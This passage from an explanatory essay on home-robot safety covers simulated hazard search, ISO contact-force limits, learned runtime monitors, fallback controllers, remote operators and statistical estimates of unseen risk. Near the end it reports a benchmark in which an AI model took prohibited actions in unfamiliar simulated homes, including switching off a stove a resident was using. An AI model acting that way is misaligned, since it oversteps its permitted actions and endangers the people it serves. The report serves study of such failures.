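| The reduced speed is still too fast for a blow to the head | 83 | 116 | 0 | 1 |
| The robot stops too slowly after someone crosses a light curtain | 15 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| Two scanners each stop only their own robot | 69 | 174 | 0 | 2 |
| The speed limit ignores the weight of the load | 25 | 71 | 0 | 0 |

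The guided search missed a flaw in one of 60 runs because it kept returning to a milder collision that already brought a good reward. The random search missed a flaw in only seven of 60 runs, so most of these flaws were fairly easy to find. The researchers could count the misses because they knew which flaws were there, whereas ARGOS's ratings do not allow such a count.

Each simulation lasts only 1.6 seconds, during which the worker can walk about 2.6 m. That is long enough to reach around a fence, but not to mop a floor and slip on it later. The program also counts only hard contact as dangerous, so it would miss spilled soup or a frightened person. Huck and colleagues say that a human must decide whether each accident is realistic, and that the method cannot guarantee a cell is safe.

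Another approach narrows the search before the simulation starts. *Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Automation Systems* (2022) first uses a simplified formal model of the cell to extract every unsafe sequence of up to ten events. This produced 22 sequences of human behaviour, which the researchers then ran in a more detailed simulation to see how dangerous they were. In one of them, a person starts the robot in a mode that overrides its safety stop, fetches a part and places it on the table while the robot is running. The search could find this sequence only because someone had included overriding the safety stop as an event in the formal model.

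### Simulated people with more to do

More recent programs use language models to give simulated people a reason to be in the room. *SocRATES* (2024) takes a short description, such as a robot delivering coffee in a quiet old-age home, and expands it into a scene that specifies where people walk, how they behave and how the robot should respond. The simulated pedestrians can walk but cannot handle objects, so the simulation can't include a resident reaching for the coffee as the robot passes, even if the language model generated that scenario.

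*Vision Language Model-based Testing of Industrial Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) describes a similar program for industrial robots. A model that processes both images and text analyzes the surroundings, generates a task for a person and plans the path they would walk. It then checks whether the result is possible. The program records earlier scenarios and how badly the robot did in each, and uses this record to make later ones more varied and useful. This could help avoid the repetition that human raters disliked in Chen and colleagues' step-by-step prompts.

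*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) replaces the usual simulator with a model that generates video of what the robot's actions would look like. The researchers leave out obviously dangerous requests, such as pouring bleach onto an electronic device, because a filter can reject these before the robot moves. They keep ambiguous requests whose danger depends on how the robot carries them out. In one example, the robot is told "Quick, grab the red block!" while a person's hand is nearby, and in the generated video the gripper touches the hand as it reaches for the block.

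A check made before the robot moves, like SafeGate's, could easily accept this command. However, the video model doesn't calculate forces the way a physics simulator does, so a video can show that the gripper touches a hand, but not reliably how hard it presses.

### Describing thousands of scenes at once

Testers can vary a scene systematically by describing it in Scenic, a programming language for simulated surroundings. Each number in the description can be a range, and the program picks a value from it for every run. For example, a single description in the driving benchmark *ScenicRules* (2026) covers many target speeds and braking forces. Scenic was designed mainly for self-driving cars, but *GzScenic* (2021) connects it to Gazebo, a widely used simulator for other robots.

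For the soup robot, a tester could specify that a child starts between two and four metres away and runs straight towards the robot at any speed from 0 to 2 m/s. If the robot starts braking gently when the child is 1.5 m away, then by the earlier calculation a child faster than 1.2 m/s will reach it before it stops. If all speeds are equally likely, this happens in 40% of the scenes, so a handful of random runs would almost certainly reveal it.

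Random runs work less well when dangerous scenes are rare. If an accident needs three independent conditions that each occur in 5% of scenes, it happens in one scene out of 8,000. VerifAI, a set of tools from Seshia's research group, therefore uses earlier results to steer the search. If a child passes within 10 cm of the robot in one run, nearby speeds and directions are worth trying next. Researchers have used VerifAI and Scenic together to find faults in an aircraft taxiing system that relies on a neural network.

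Tsai and colleagues cite VerifAI alongside newer work, including FATE-VLA, a 2026 method of generating tests for models that turn images and instructions into robot movements. Much of this research faces the same difficulty of finding scenes that are dangerous enough to expose a failure and still plausible enough to occur. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) calls this the central challenge.

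### What somebody has to model first

Each of these methods can find surprising combinations, but only of things that somebody has put into it. The last column gives a household example that the method could miss as its developers describe it:

| Method | What it needs beforehand | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| ARGOS | Attributes, and a seed that mentions the danger | A cat that runs in during the delivery |
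| SafeGate | A correct description of the scene | Bleach in a bottle that the description lists as water |
| Simulated worker | A set of human movements and a definition of danger | Soup that spills without a hard collision |
| SocRATES | Abilities for the simulated pedestrians | A child who takes a cup off the robot's tray |
| Video simulator | Training videos that resemble the scene | A thorn that pops a balloon |
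| Scenic and VerifAI | Variables, ranges and a safety property | A wet floor, if the floor has no variable for wetness |

Language models are a partial exception, because they contain much information that nobody on the project wrote down. SafeGate uses some of this information by letting the model report hazards that have no template. ARGOS limits its use by forbidding objects that are not in the seed. A robot maker could run ARGOS with and without this rule and have experts sort the extra scenarios into real dangers and nonsense.

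None of these studies compares the hazards a program finds with those an independent team of experts finds for the same new home robot. Guiochet's walking frame would not be a fair test, because its diagrams and 16 hazards have been public since 2016 and a language model may have seen them during training. A fair test needs a robot with no published analysis, and preferably some planted flaws, as in Huck and colleagues' cells.

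The comparison would also have to count false alarms. If an expert spends five minutes on each of 365 scenarios, the review takes about 30 hours, which is worthwhile if it reveals even one serious hazard that the team had missed. Reviewing 100,000 scenarios would take more than four years of full-time work, so the experts would again have too many to review.

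## What protects people in a scenario that nobody listed?

Neither experts nor programs can guarantee a complete list of risk scenarios, so a home robot will probably encounter a dangerous situation that nobody analysed. Some protections can still work because they limit harm regardless of how the situation began. For example, a light, slow robot does less damage in a collision, whether a child was chasing a cat or a guest had slipped on a rug.

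### How hard may a robot bump into someone?

When a robot bumps into a person, part of the energy pushes the person away and the rest squeezes the body. If the two don't bounce apart, the energy that goes into squeezing is

$$E=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mu v^{2},\qquad \mu=\frac{1}{\dfrac{1}{m_{\text{person}}}+\dfrac{1}{m_{\text{robot}}}}$$

Here $v$ is the speed at which the two approach each other. The masses are "effective" masses, meaning the share of each body's mass that takes part in the collision.

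ISO published limits for such contact in 2016, in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for industrial robots that work beside people. It treats the chest as a spring with a stiffness of 25 N per millimetre and allows a brief force of 280 N. A spring that pushes back with force $F$ stores an energy of $F^2/2k$, where $k$ is its stiffness, so the limit is

$$E_{\max}=\frac{280^2}{2\times 25{,}000}\approx 1.6\ \text{J}$$

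The specification sets a person's effective mass at the chest at 40 kg. For a robot arm, it counts half the mass of the moving parts plus the load. An arm with 30 kg of moving parts and a 5 kg load therefore has an effective mass of 20 kg. That gives $\mu\approx 13.3$ kg, and the highest permissible speed is

$$v=\sqrt{\frac{2\times 1.6}{13.3}}\approx 0.49\ \text{m/s}$$

At this speed the robot has 2.4 J of kinetic energy. The chest absorbs 1.6 J in the collision, and the remaining 0.8 J keeps the robot and the person moving together. If the soup robot also has an effective mass of 20 kg, its speed of 0.6 m/s is too high, because the chest would absorb 2.4 J.

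The permissible speed falls as the robot gets heavier, but only to a point. In the table, the rows for NEO assume that its whole body counts towards the collision, since all of it moves:

| Robot | Effective mass | Highest speed for 1.6 J at the chest |
|---|---|---|
| The arm in the example | 20 kg | 0.49 m/s |
| NEO with empty hands | 30 kg | 0.43 m/s |
| NEO carrying 25 kg | 55 kg | 0.37 m/s |
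| An extremely heavy robot | No limit | 0.28 m/s |

The last row applies only if the person is free to move back. A person standing against a wall can't move back, and the motors may keep pushing. For such lasting contact, the specification halves the permissible force at the chest to 140 N, which cuts the permissible energy to a quarter.

In 2025, ISO moved the specification's requirements for working beside people into ISO 10218-2, its standard for complete industrial robot installations. That standard doesn't apply to consumer products or to service robots that the public can approach. A maker of home robots can still use its force and pressure limits, but they weren't meant for families. The pressure limits come from experiments at the University of Mainz that measured the pressure at which 100 healthy adults began to feel pain.

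The adult limits can transfer badly to a toddler. A toddler who weighs 12 kg has a lower $\mu$ than an adult, so with the adult limit of 1.6 J, the formula would let the 20 kg robot move at 0.65 m/s, faster than it could near an adult worker. This result is absurd because the formula accounts for the toddler's lower mass but not for their smaller, weaker chest. Height matters too, since a gripper 85 cm above the floor is level with an adult's hip but a small child's face. Under the specification, designers should prevent contact with the face and skull wherever reasonably practicable, which is difficult for a robot that has to put a bowl on a table.

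Limiting the robot's speed doesn't limit the collision speed $v$ either, because $v$ includes the person's movement. A 15 kg child who runs into a stationary 20 kg robot at 2 m/s produces about 17 J, more than ten times the adult limit. Running into a heavy table would be at least as harmful, and families accept that risk. Padding helps by spreading the force and lengthening the impact, so NEO's soft body should provide some protection.

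Contact limits don't protect people from being scalded by water from a kettle. A litre of water at 95 °C gives off about 240,000 J of heat as it cools to body temperature, or 150,000 times the energy limit for the chest. ISO's pressure limits would rule out pressing a bare knife blade against someone, but the designer can apply them only if they know that the robot will hold a knife. In a factory, the designer usually knows the tool in advance. A robot can also cause a death by handing somebody the wrong medicine, which involves no contact energy.

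### When contact is part of the task

A robot that helps people get dressed has to touch them. If its software treats every possible contact as dangerous, the robot may find no permissible movement and stay still, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem.

*Provably Safe and Efficient Motion Planning with Uncertain Human Dynamics* (Li, Figueroa and colleagues, 2021) addresses this with a planner developed at MIT. The planner learns from recordings how a person's hand moves, then calculates regions that should contain the hand's position and velocity over the next few steps. An ordinary planner would keep the robot out of the position regions, but this robot's gripper holds the armhole of a jacket, so it must stay within about 8 cm of the arm, where those regions are.

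The MIT planner therefore accepts a movement if it either avoids the person or keeps any impact gentle. This follows Lasota and colleagues' definition of safety, except that Lasota's group wanted robots to avoid contact whenever possible and Li and colleagues give neither option priority. They measure the impact as

$$\Omega=(1+e)\,\mu\,\lVert v_{\text{robot}}-v_{\text{person}}\rVert$$

with the same combined mass $\mu$ as before. The number $e$ is 0 if the two stay together after the impact and 1 if they bounce apart without losing energy. $\Omega$ depends on the difference between the two velocities, so the robot may move quickly if the arm is moving the same way. With a combined mass of 1 kg and no bounce, for example, an upper limit of 1 on $\Omega$ allows a difference of 1 m/s.

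Li and colleagues first tested the planner in simulation, with 15 kinds of human behaviour. It reached the goal in fewer steps than a version that had to avoid all contact, and neither version caused an impact above the limit. Then they had a robot pull a sleeveless jacket onto a volunteer's arm. With the 8 cm limit, the planner that allowed gentle contact finished in 11 steps and 29 seconds, while the one that avoided contact needed 49 steps and almost four minutes.

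This case study had only one participant. She started with her fist already in the armhole, and the software assumed that she kept her elbow straight. A frail patient with a stiff shoulder would be a harder test.

Li and colleagues also prove that their planner keeps the person safe with high probability. The proof assumes that the person moves smoothly and in a fixed pattern, even during a collision, and that the robot has a safety stop that never leads to injury. The proof's margin for uncertainty was so cautious that it would have kept the robot from finishing. The researchers used a fixed margin in the experiments instead, so the good results don't come with the full mathematical guarantee.

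The dressing robot took nearly three seconds to plan and carry out each step, and a person can pull an arm away much faster than that. Li and colleagues rely on a separate controller that makes the robot yield when somebody pushes against it, so its arm gives way when a person suddenly flinches, whatever caused the flinch.

### Learning when to raise the alarm

A robot can try to notice that it is getting into trouble, rather than make contact gentler. *Runtime Monitoring under Uncertainty in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Torfah, 2025) describes runtime monitoring as collecting information from a running system, checking whether the system still satisfies a given property, and starting a recovery if necessary. A simple monitor for the soup robot could check whether anybody is within 1.5 m. This is the kind of checkable assumption that Seshia and colleagues recommend.

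Such a rule is harder to write for a robot that depends on a neural network, because the network might fail in combinations of light, steam and clutter that no engineer can state in advance. The network's own confidence is a poor warning, because neural networks can be very confident and wrong. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models*, from 2022, proposes learning a monitor from examples. The monitor uses only data that the robot can observe during operation to predict whether the robot is about to leave its operational design domain (ODD).

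VerifAI, the toolkit that Torfah, Junges and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, present, supports this kind of learning with simulated runs. For the soup robot, the procedure could look like this:

1. **Sample.** A simulator runs 1,000 deliveries with different children, floors and lighting. It knows everybody's exact position, but the training data keep only what the robot's own sensors would register.
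2. **Label.** A program cuts each run into short windows and marks a window as dangerous if somebody touches the moving robot within the next second.
3. **Learn.** A learning program looks for rules that separate the dangerous windows from the safe ones. It might arrive at "raise the alarm if somebody within 1.5 m is approaching".
4. **Search for counterexamples.** New runs show where the rule fails. In one, a child stands still a metre away, so there is no alarm, and then the child suddenly runs at the robot.
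5. **Refine.** The failures go into the training data, and the program learns again. The new rule might include an alarm for any child within 1.3 m, moving or not.

The 1.3 m consists of the 30 cm the robot needs to brake gently and the metre a child can cover in that second from a standing start. False alarms also count as counterexamples. If the robot brakes every time a parent stands at the cooker, those runs go back into the training data.

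These researchers use "ODD" a little differently from the road standards, to mean the conditions under which the system turns out to be safe, even if its maker never wrote them down. *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees* (Cluitmans, 2025) restates their definition. Let $\sigma$ be what the sensors have recorded so far, and $d$ the number of steps the monitor should look ahead. $\sigma$ lies inside the ODD if every run that could have produced it stays safe for another $d$ steps.

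"Every run" is a strict condition. Suppose the robot's camera records the same picture of a sofa whether or not a child is crouching behind it. A child jumps out in one of the possible runs, so the picture lies outside the ODD, and a perfect monitor would raise the alarm at every such sofa, even with no child behind it.

Torfah's newer approach weighs the possibilities instead. The monitor adds up the risk in each situation that could explain the sensor data, multiplied by how probable that situation is, and raises the alarm if the total exceeds a threshold. Say that something moves at the edge of the sofa. The robot's model gives a probability of 0.3 that it is a child and 0.7 that it is a cat, and the chance of a scald is 0.2 with a child and 0.01 with a cat. The total is

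$$0.3\times 0.2+0.7\times 0.01=0.067$$

With a threshold of 0.05, the robot stops. The probabilities are uncertain, so Torfah also considers models that use ranges. If the probability of a child is anywhere from 0.1 to 0.4, the total lies between 0.029 and 0.086, and a cautious monitor uses the higher figure. In Torfah's own example, an aircraft is coming in to land while vehicles move on the ground, and its monitor has to estimate the risk of a collision from an imperfect camera system's output.

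A learned monitor can raise the alarm in a scenario that nobody listed if the scenario looks dangerous in the data the monitor uses. The 1.3 m rule applies regardless of why the child is there. But if all the simulated floors were dry, the monitor won't have learned to react to a wet one, and the robot will slide further than it did in any run in the training data.

### How well do the monitors do?

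The 2022 paper on black-box models tests its method on a driving case study, and most later tests of similar monitors also involve simulated cars. Cluitmans' bachelor's thesis, which one of Torfah's co-authors supervised, tries a variation of the method in three increasingly complex scenarios where a moving car must not hit a parked one. The monitor is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the sensor data, and the car brakes when the monitor raises the alarm.

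Cluitmans measures how often the car still crashes and how often the alarm goes off. Both figures are necessary because a monitor that always raises the alarm prevents every crash by never letting the car drive. In the simple scenarios, crashes became very rare and the alarm rate stayed stable. In more complex ones, the trees fitted their training examples too closely and raised far more alarms than there were crashes to prevent. These scenes contained only two cars, one of them parked, and were much simpler than a kitchen at dinner time.

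Cluitmans also counts late alarms. A monitor can correctly predict a crash, but too late for a moving car to stop. The soup robot needs a full second to stop, so an alarm half a second before a collision is nearly useless.

Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms in a home, because most moments there are safe. Suppose a monitor checks once a second for eight hours a day, catches 99% of dangerous moments and wrongly raises the alarm in 1% of safe ones. If a day contains three dangerous moments, the monitor will probably catch all of them, but it will also raise about 288 false alarms. If the robot stops for ten seconds each time, it will stand still unnecessarily for 48 minutes a day, and few families would leave such a monitor switched on.

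*Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (2022) describes a monitor with a statistical guarantee. A program predicts the rest of a run, and the researchers measure how far off its predictions were on past runs. With 99 past runs and a permitted error rate of 5%, they would sort the errors by size and use the 95th smallest as a safety margin. If the margin is 25 cm, the monitor treats the run as safe when the program predicts that the robot will pass a child at 40 cm, but raises the alarm when the predicted distance is 20 cm.

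The researchers tested this on two neural networks that keep a simulated car in its lane, with 100 test runs for each. The monitor never wrongly reported "safe" for one network and did so in one run for the other. That is a good result, but the researchers counted every run in which the monitor raised the alarm as a success, even if the alarm was unnecessary. The guarantee also requires new runs to resemble the past ones statistically. It therefore doesn't hold after a family has a baby or rearranges the living room, which is when they most need the monitor.

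*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* proposes a fast monitor for home robots that runs outside the main AI model. It would track the user, the robot's body and the room at a high rate, using fixed rules, a small model for images and text, or both. If a person steps into the robot's way, the monitor could slow or stop the robot under predefined safety rules without waiting for the main model. This seems sensible because a large model may take seconds to respond. But it is a design proposal, and nobody appears to have published a test of a learned ODD monitor on a robot working in a real home.

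### A simple controller in reserve

An alarm is useful only if the robot then does something safer. Simplex, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001, has two controllers and a switch. A complex controller does the robot's normal work, and nobody has to prove that it is safe. A simple controller does little except bring the robot into a safe state, so engineers have a real chance of verifying it. The switch transfers control to the simple controller while there is still time to reach that state.

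For the soup robot, the complex controller could be a neural network that plans the route and the simple one a program that brakes gently. By the earlier calculation, braking must begin while a person who moves at up to 1.2 m/s is still more than 1.5 m away. If the switch checks the distance 20 times a second, the gap can shrink by another

$$(0.6+1.2)\times 0.05=0.09\ \text{m}$$

between two checks. The switch must therefore act at 1.59 m. The calculation stays the same whatever the neural network was trying to do, and this is the great attraction of Simplex for a robot that takes open-ended requests.

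Li and colleagues' planner similarly requires every plan to end with the robot at rest, so the robot always has a way to stop before it starts to move. If the planner finds no new safe plan at the next step, the robot finishes the old one and then stays still.

The verified controller's safety proof holds only while the engineers' assumptions are true. If the proof assumes that the robot can stop within 30 cm, it no longer holds on a wet floor, where the robot may need 60 cm. The two controllers also often depend on the same sensors. If the distance sensor misses a child behind a glass door, the switch between them does not trigger. A separate bumper that cuts the drive on contact would still work, but only after the robot has touched the child.

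### When stopping does harm

For the foundry arm, stopping is nearly always the right fallback. A home robot may be in the middle of something that it can't safely leave unfinished:

| When the alarm comes, the robot is... | What could happen if it simply stops | A better fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting a patient out of a chair | The patient hangs half-standing and falls | Lower the patient back onto the seat |
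| Pulling a sleeve over somebody's arm | The arm stays trapped at a painful angle | Loosen the grip and yield when the person pulls |
| Carrying a hot pan | A toddler reaches up and pulls the handle | Put the pan on a high, stable surface |
| Driving through a narrow hallway | Nobody can get past in a fire | Move to the nearest wide spot |

Guiochet's analysis of the walking frame included the first case, with a low battery as the cause. Li and colleagues exclude it from their proof for dressing by assuming that a person near a stationary robot is safe. That assumption seems reasonable for a volunteer who can step back, but less so for a patient who is leaning on the robot.

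Even the gripper has no fallback that is safe in every case. If it stays closed when the power fails, it won't drop a pan on anyone, but it also won't release a child's trapped hand. Opening would free the hand but drop the pan.

So the robot does need some information about its situation, but much less than a full risk scenario would contain. A maker could define one fallback for an empty gripper, one for a harmless object, one for a dangerous object and one for contact with a person. Experts can examine four fallbacks thoroughly, regardless of what led the robot to use them. However, the robot still has to tell the cases apart. If it mistakes a flask of boiling tea for a cold one, it will choose the wrong fallback without detecting the error.

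Better fallbacks are also harder to verify, because they can be nearly as complicated as the tasks they replace. Braking needs a motor and a brake, whereas putting down a pan needs a working arm, a free surface and a camera to find that surface. If the alarm was triggered because steam blinded the depth camera, the robot can't use that camera to find a place for the pan.

A maker can avoid some of these cases by changing the task. The robot could carry hot dishes only in a locked container, so that stopping is safe at any moment. For lifting patients, it could use a frame that holds the person's weight without power. Neither change requires the robot to identify what went wrong. But a locked container can't be used for some tasks, such as stirring a pan of hot oil.

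### Calling a remote operator

If the robot has stopped and can't determine what to do next, it can request help from a person. 1X employees already steer NEO remotely, but owners book these sessions for unfamiliar chores. An emergency fallback would need an operator available at any moment.

Remote operators react too late to protect people from a collision. If the connection takes 0.2 seconds and an operator who is already watching needs a second to react, a robot moving at 0.6 m/s travels 72 cm before the operator's command has any effect. An operator who has to accept a call and look around an unfamiliar kitchen might need ten seconds, during which the robot would cover six metres. The robot must therefore reach a safe state by itself and stay in it until help arrives. An operator can then guide it out of the hallway or find a place for the pan.

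Watching a robot all day in case something goes wrong is also dull work, and people's attention drifts. One operator per robot would cost too much, so a company would presumably have its operators answer calls from many homes. If each robot in a fleet of 10,000 needed help for five minutes twice a day, and the calls came evenly around the clock, about 70 operators would have to be on duty. But if half the calls came in two hours around dinner time, the company would need more than 400 operators during those hours to avoid leaving some robots waiting for help.

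Human control isn't automatically safe either. NEO was slow and unsteady in its early press trial even with a person steering it. The operator sees the room through the robot's cameras and can't feel whether the floor is slippery or a handle is hot.

Privacy protections make it harder for an operator to help in an emergency. 1X has said that its operators connect only with the owner's approval and that its software can blur people in the picture. Both are good protections against a stranger looking around a bedroom, but a parent in the shower cannot approve a connection. Blurring could also hide whether a child's fingers are in the gripper, which the operator needs to see before opening or closing it. 1X could let owners agree in advance to an unblurred connection when the robot reports an emergency, but a false alarm would then switch on a live camera in somebody's home. With a monitor like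 the one in the example above, that could happen hundreds of times a day.

A network failure cuts the operator off from the robots, possibly from thousands at once. If the robots' main AI model runs on a distant server, the same outage can also stop them, and they will all need help while no operator can reach them. The fallback that protects the family then has to run on the robot itself.

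## How much testing would show that the remaining risk is small?

A manufacturer that cannot list every scenario can still operate robots and count the injuries. This count includes injuries from scenarios that nobody foresaw. But serious injuries should be rare, and it takes a long time to show that they are.

### The rule of three

Suppose that serious injuries happen independently of each other, at an average rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The probability of having none in $N$ hours is $e^{-\lambda N}$. If a rate would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time, it is reasonable to rule it out. The highest rate that survives this test is

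$$e^{-\lambda N}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad\lambda=\frac{\ln 20}{N}\approx\frac{3}{N}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three: $N$ hours without a serious injury put the rate below about $3/N$ with 95% confidence.

To claim less than one serious injury per million hours, a maker needs 3 million hours of operation without a serious injury. One robot running day and night would take about 342 years to reach that total, and 1,000 robots working two hours a day would take about four. If one serious injury happens, the maker needs 4.7 million hours to make the same claim, which would take the 1,000 robots more than two extra years.

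Even then, one injury per million hours may be too many. If each robot ran two hours a day, a fleet of 1,000 would injure somebody about every 16 months, and a fleet of a million would injure about two people a day.

Self-driving cars have the same problem. *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate that they would need 6.61 billion kilometres of testing, derived from the average distance between fatal accidents on German motorways.

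The count is valid only while the software and the way people use the robot stay the same. If the maker of those 1,000 robots releases a major update every three months, each version collects only about 182,000 hours. If no injuries occur in that time, the maker can claim a rate below one injury per 61,000 hours, which is about 16 times weaker than the claim it wanted. The maker could argue that an update to the robot's voice doesn't affect its arm, so the old hours still count. This argument is harder to make if a single neural network controls both speech and movement. Use can also change without an update, for example when parents start to trust the robot and stop watching it.

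The result is also an average over all homes. If 10% of the 3 million hours were in homes with toddlers, the maker has only 300,000 hours of evidence about those homes, and can claim only that the rate there is below one injury per 100,000 hours. The calculation also assumes that the maker hears about every injury. If families report only half of them, the true rate could be twice the calculated limit.

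### How many kinds of event are still unseen?

A fleet produces far more minor events than serious injuries, and a maker can learn from them sooner. Suppose the robots log 10,000 events, such as dropped objects, unexpected stops and light contact with people. Engineers sort these into kinds and find that 120 kinds occurred exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the British mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the probability that the next event will be of a new kind:

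$$P(\text{new kind})\approx\frac{\text{kinds seen exactly once}}{\text{all events}}=\frac{120}{10{,}000}=1.2\%$$

If any one of the 10,000 events had been the latest, it would have been new to the engineers only if no other event on the list was of the same kind. This is true of 120 events, or 1.2%, so the next 1,000 events should include about a dozen new kinds.

This gives a number for the row that Kaplan and Garrick labelled "other", at least for the kinds of event that the robots log. But it does not show how much damage the new kinds will do. They could all be as harmless as dropping a sock, or one of them could put a child in hospital.

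The estimate also depends on how the engineers categorize events. If they describe every event in so much detail that no two are alike, the estimate is 100%. If their only categories are "dropped something", "stopped" and "touched someone", the estimate is zero, because each has occurred many times. The engineers therefore have to set the categories before they see the result, so that they can't choose categories that give the estimate they want.

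### Collecting every scenario

In related work on cars, Hauer and colleagues ask when engineers have recorded enough traffic to have seen every type of scenario. They treat this as a coupon collector's problem. A child who buys football stickers one at a time soon has most of the album, but waits a long time for the last few. With 100 equally common stickers, filling the album takes 519 purchases on average, including 100 to get the last sticker.

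Traffic scenarios aren't equally common, so Hauer and colleagues count how often each known type, such as a lane change or emergency braking, occurs in recorded drives. They then add an imaginary type that nobody has seen and give it a small probability. A program draws scenarios at random until every type has appeared, including the imaginary one, and repeats this many times. Engineers can stop recording if they have more scenarios than 95% or 99% of the simulated runs needed and no new type has turned up.

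The table gives the number of recorded scenarios needed for 95%. The six-type city data come from real drives, and the other rows are fictional.

| Data | Known types | Probability of the rarest known type | Needed if the unseen type is 1 in 1,000 | Needed if it is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, small collection | 15 | 1 in 40 | 2,991 | 29,966 |
| Motorway, large collection | 45 | about 1 in 330 | 3,001 | 30,312 |
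| City, small collection | 6 | about 1 in 530 | 3,063 | 29,988 |
| City, large collection | 30 | 1 in 10,000 | 46,007 | 47,876 |

In the first three rows, the number of known types makes almost no difference, and the answers are close to those from the rule of three, which gives $3/0.001=3{,}000$ and $3/0.0001=30{,}000$. The rarest type determines how long the collection takes, because while the engineers collect 3,000 scenarios to find a type that occurs once in 1,000, they will see a type that occurs once in 40 about 75 times.

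The last row is higher because the large city collection contains 15 rare types, and the program has to run until all of them have appeared. A 95% chance of seeing a single type with a probability of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 scenarios, but the same chance of seeing five such types takes about 46,000. Homes probably have a great many rare types. With 1,000 of them, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000, even a million scenarios would give only about a 95% chance of seeing them all.

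In one example, Hauer and colleagues have 50,000 motorway scenarios. They calculate that 46,561 are enough for a 99% probability that a scenario type as common as 1 in 10,000 would have turned up if it existed. They go a bit too far when they conclude that, with a probability of 99%, no unseen type that common exists, because the calculation doesn't give the probability that such a type exists. For a type ten times rarer, they would need 512,982 scenarios, and they admit that it is hard to choose in advance how rare a type to look for.

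The method can suggest that engineers know all the types above a certain frequency, but not that they have tested each type enough to show that the remaining risk is small.

### Why a home is harder to sample than a road

The coupon calculation assumes that the recorded scenarios are independent of each other and come from the places where the system will work. Hauer and colleagues warn that more driving in flat country is unlikely to reveal scenarios that occur in mountains. This problem is extreme in homes. A robot that makes 3,000 deliveries in an apartment without stairs goes down the same hallway every time, and another 3,000 deliveries there would provide no evidence about stairs.

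For features that stay the same in a home, the relevant sample size is the number of homes the maker has tested. By the rule of three, if 30 randomly chosen homes show no problem, up to about 10% of all homes could still have it. To lower that limit to one home in 1,000, the maker would need to test about 3,000 homes and find no problem in any of them. Those homes would also have to be typical, and the first families to pay $20,000 for a robot probably don't live in typical homes.

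The probabilities also have to stay constant, but in a family's home they change when a baby learns to walk, a grandparent moves in or somebody puts candles on a Christmas tree.

Somebody must also be able to recognise a new type. In the real city data, researchers had defined the six types by hand and assigned every drive to one of them. Hauer and colleagues point out that this prevents the discovery of a seventh. They add that a new object, such as a kangaroo, may be enough to challenge a car; in a home, it could be almost anything the family buys.

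A maker can fill some gaps in its testing deliberately instead of waiting for chance to fill them. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) ask whether scenarios collected from driving data cover all relevant aspects of a vehicle's ODD. The maker of a home robot could likewise check how many hours its robots have spent on each kind of floor or near people of each age, and then test the missing conditions. This works only for conditions that the ODD mentions.

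### How do robots do in homes they have never seen?

In September 2026 Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, published results from 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area where it had collected no training data. Adcock (2026), the chief executive, wrote on X that the company had rented the homes, and posted four hours of video. 박 (2026), in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, lists the results for each task:

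| Task | What counted as success | Time limit | Successes in 140 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy the living room | All 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket | One minute per toy | 56 (40%) |
| Fold towels | All four towels folded and in a basket | Three minutes per towel | 87 (62%) |
| Make the bed | Pillows and duvet corners in the top third of the bed, duvet smooth | One minute per pillow and per side of the duvet | 94 (67%) |

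Together, that is 237 successes in 420 attempts, or 56%. There was no partial credit, so a robot that put away 14 of 15 toys failed. If each of 14 toys is equally likely to end up in the basket, independently of the others, a 40% success rate for the room means about 94% per toy.

According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026), Figure set the grading rules beforehand and counted an attempt as failed whenever a person had to intervene for safety. It had trained a separate version of the robot's software for each task, using data from other places that excluded the toys, towels and bedding used in the test. An otherwise identical model that had not first been trained on Figure's large collection of human behaviour data succeeded in 35 of 420 attempts.

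This is a demanding test of tidying, and better than a demonstration in the company's own kitchen. But Figure ran it, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that nobody had independently peer-reviewed the results. 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports that others in the industry say the model doesn't generalise at all. That seems too harsh, since the robot made 94 beds in unfamiliar homes, but three chores are a narrow basis for any claim about housework in general. According to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, Figure itself cautions that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved.

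The test is too small to provide much evidence of safety. Even if every attempt had used its full time limit, the 420 attempts would have lasted about 72 hours in total. Completing those 72 hours without a serious injury would only put the rate of such injuries below one per 24 hours of operation. Supporting the claim of one per million hours would take roughly 40,000 times as much testing. The rented homes also presumably had no toddlers in them during the attempts.

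Academic tests give researchers more control over the home, but the recent ones are simulations. *HomeLoop* (2026) tests AI models that control a robot together with connected household devices. The researchers ran Gemma 4 31B, an AI model from Google, in one main house and then on 174 combinations of task and home in ten other homes. They had checked that a scripted program could complete all 174, but Gemma passed 73, or 42%. If every home had been like the main house, it would have passed 105, or 60%.

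The safety results changed even more. Gemma took no prohibited actions in the main house, but it took them in 15 runs in the other homes. The researchers tried one cooking task in eight homes, and in seven of them Gemma switched off the stove while a resident was using it. More runs in the main house might never have revealed this. These results support the researchers' conclusion that such models need tests in many homes with different layouts and equipment.

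*LIVIN* (2026) uses detailed digital copies of 30 lived-in homes, in which a simulated humanoid has to walk around and handle objects. It covers 35 tasks with three attempts each. GPT-6 Astra had the highest success rate in all four groups of tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's success rate ranged from 0% to 20% across the groups, and a model designed for humanoids completed no tasks. None of the three models had been trained in these homes. All three attempts at a task started from the same arrangement, so the results are little evidence of how a model would perform after somebody moved the chairs.

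### Why task success doesn't measure safety

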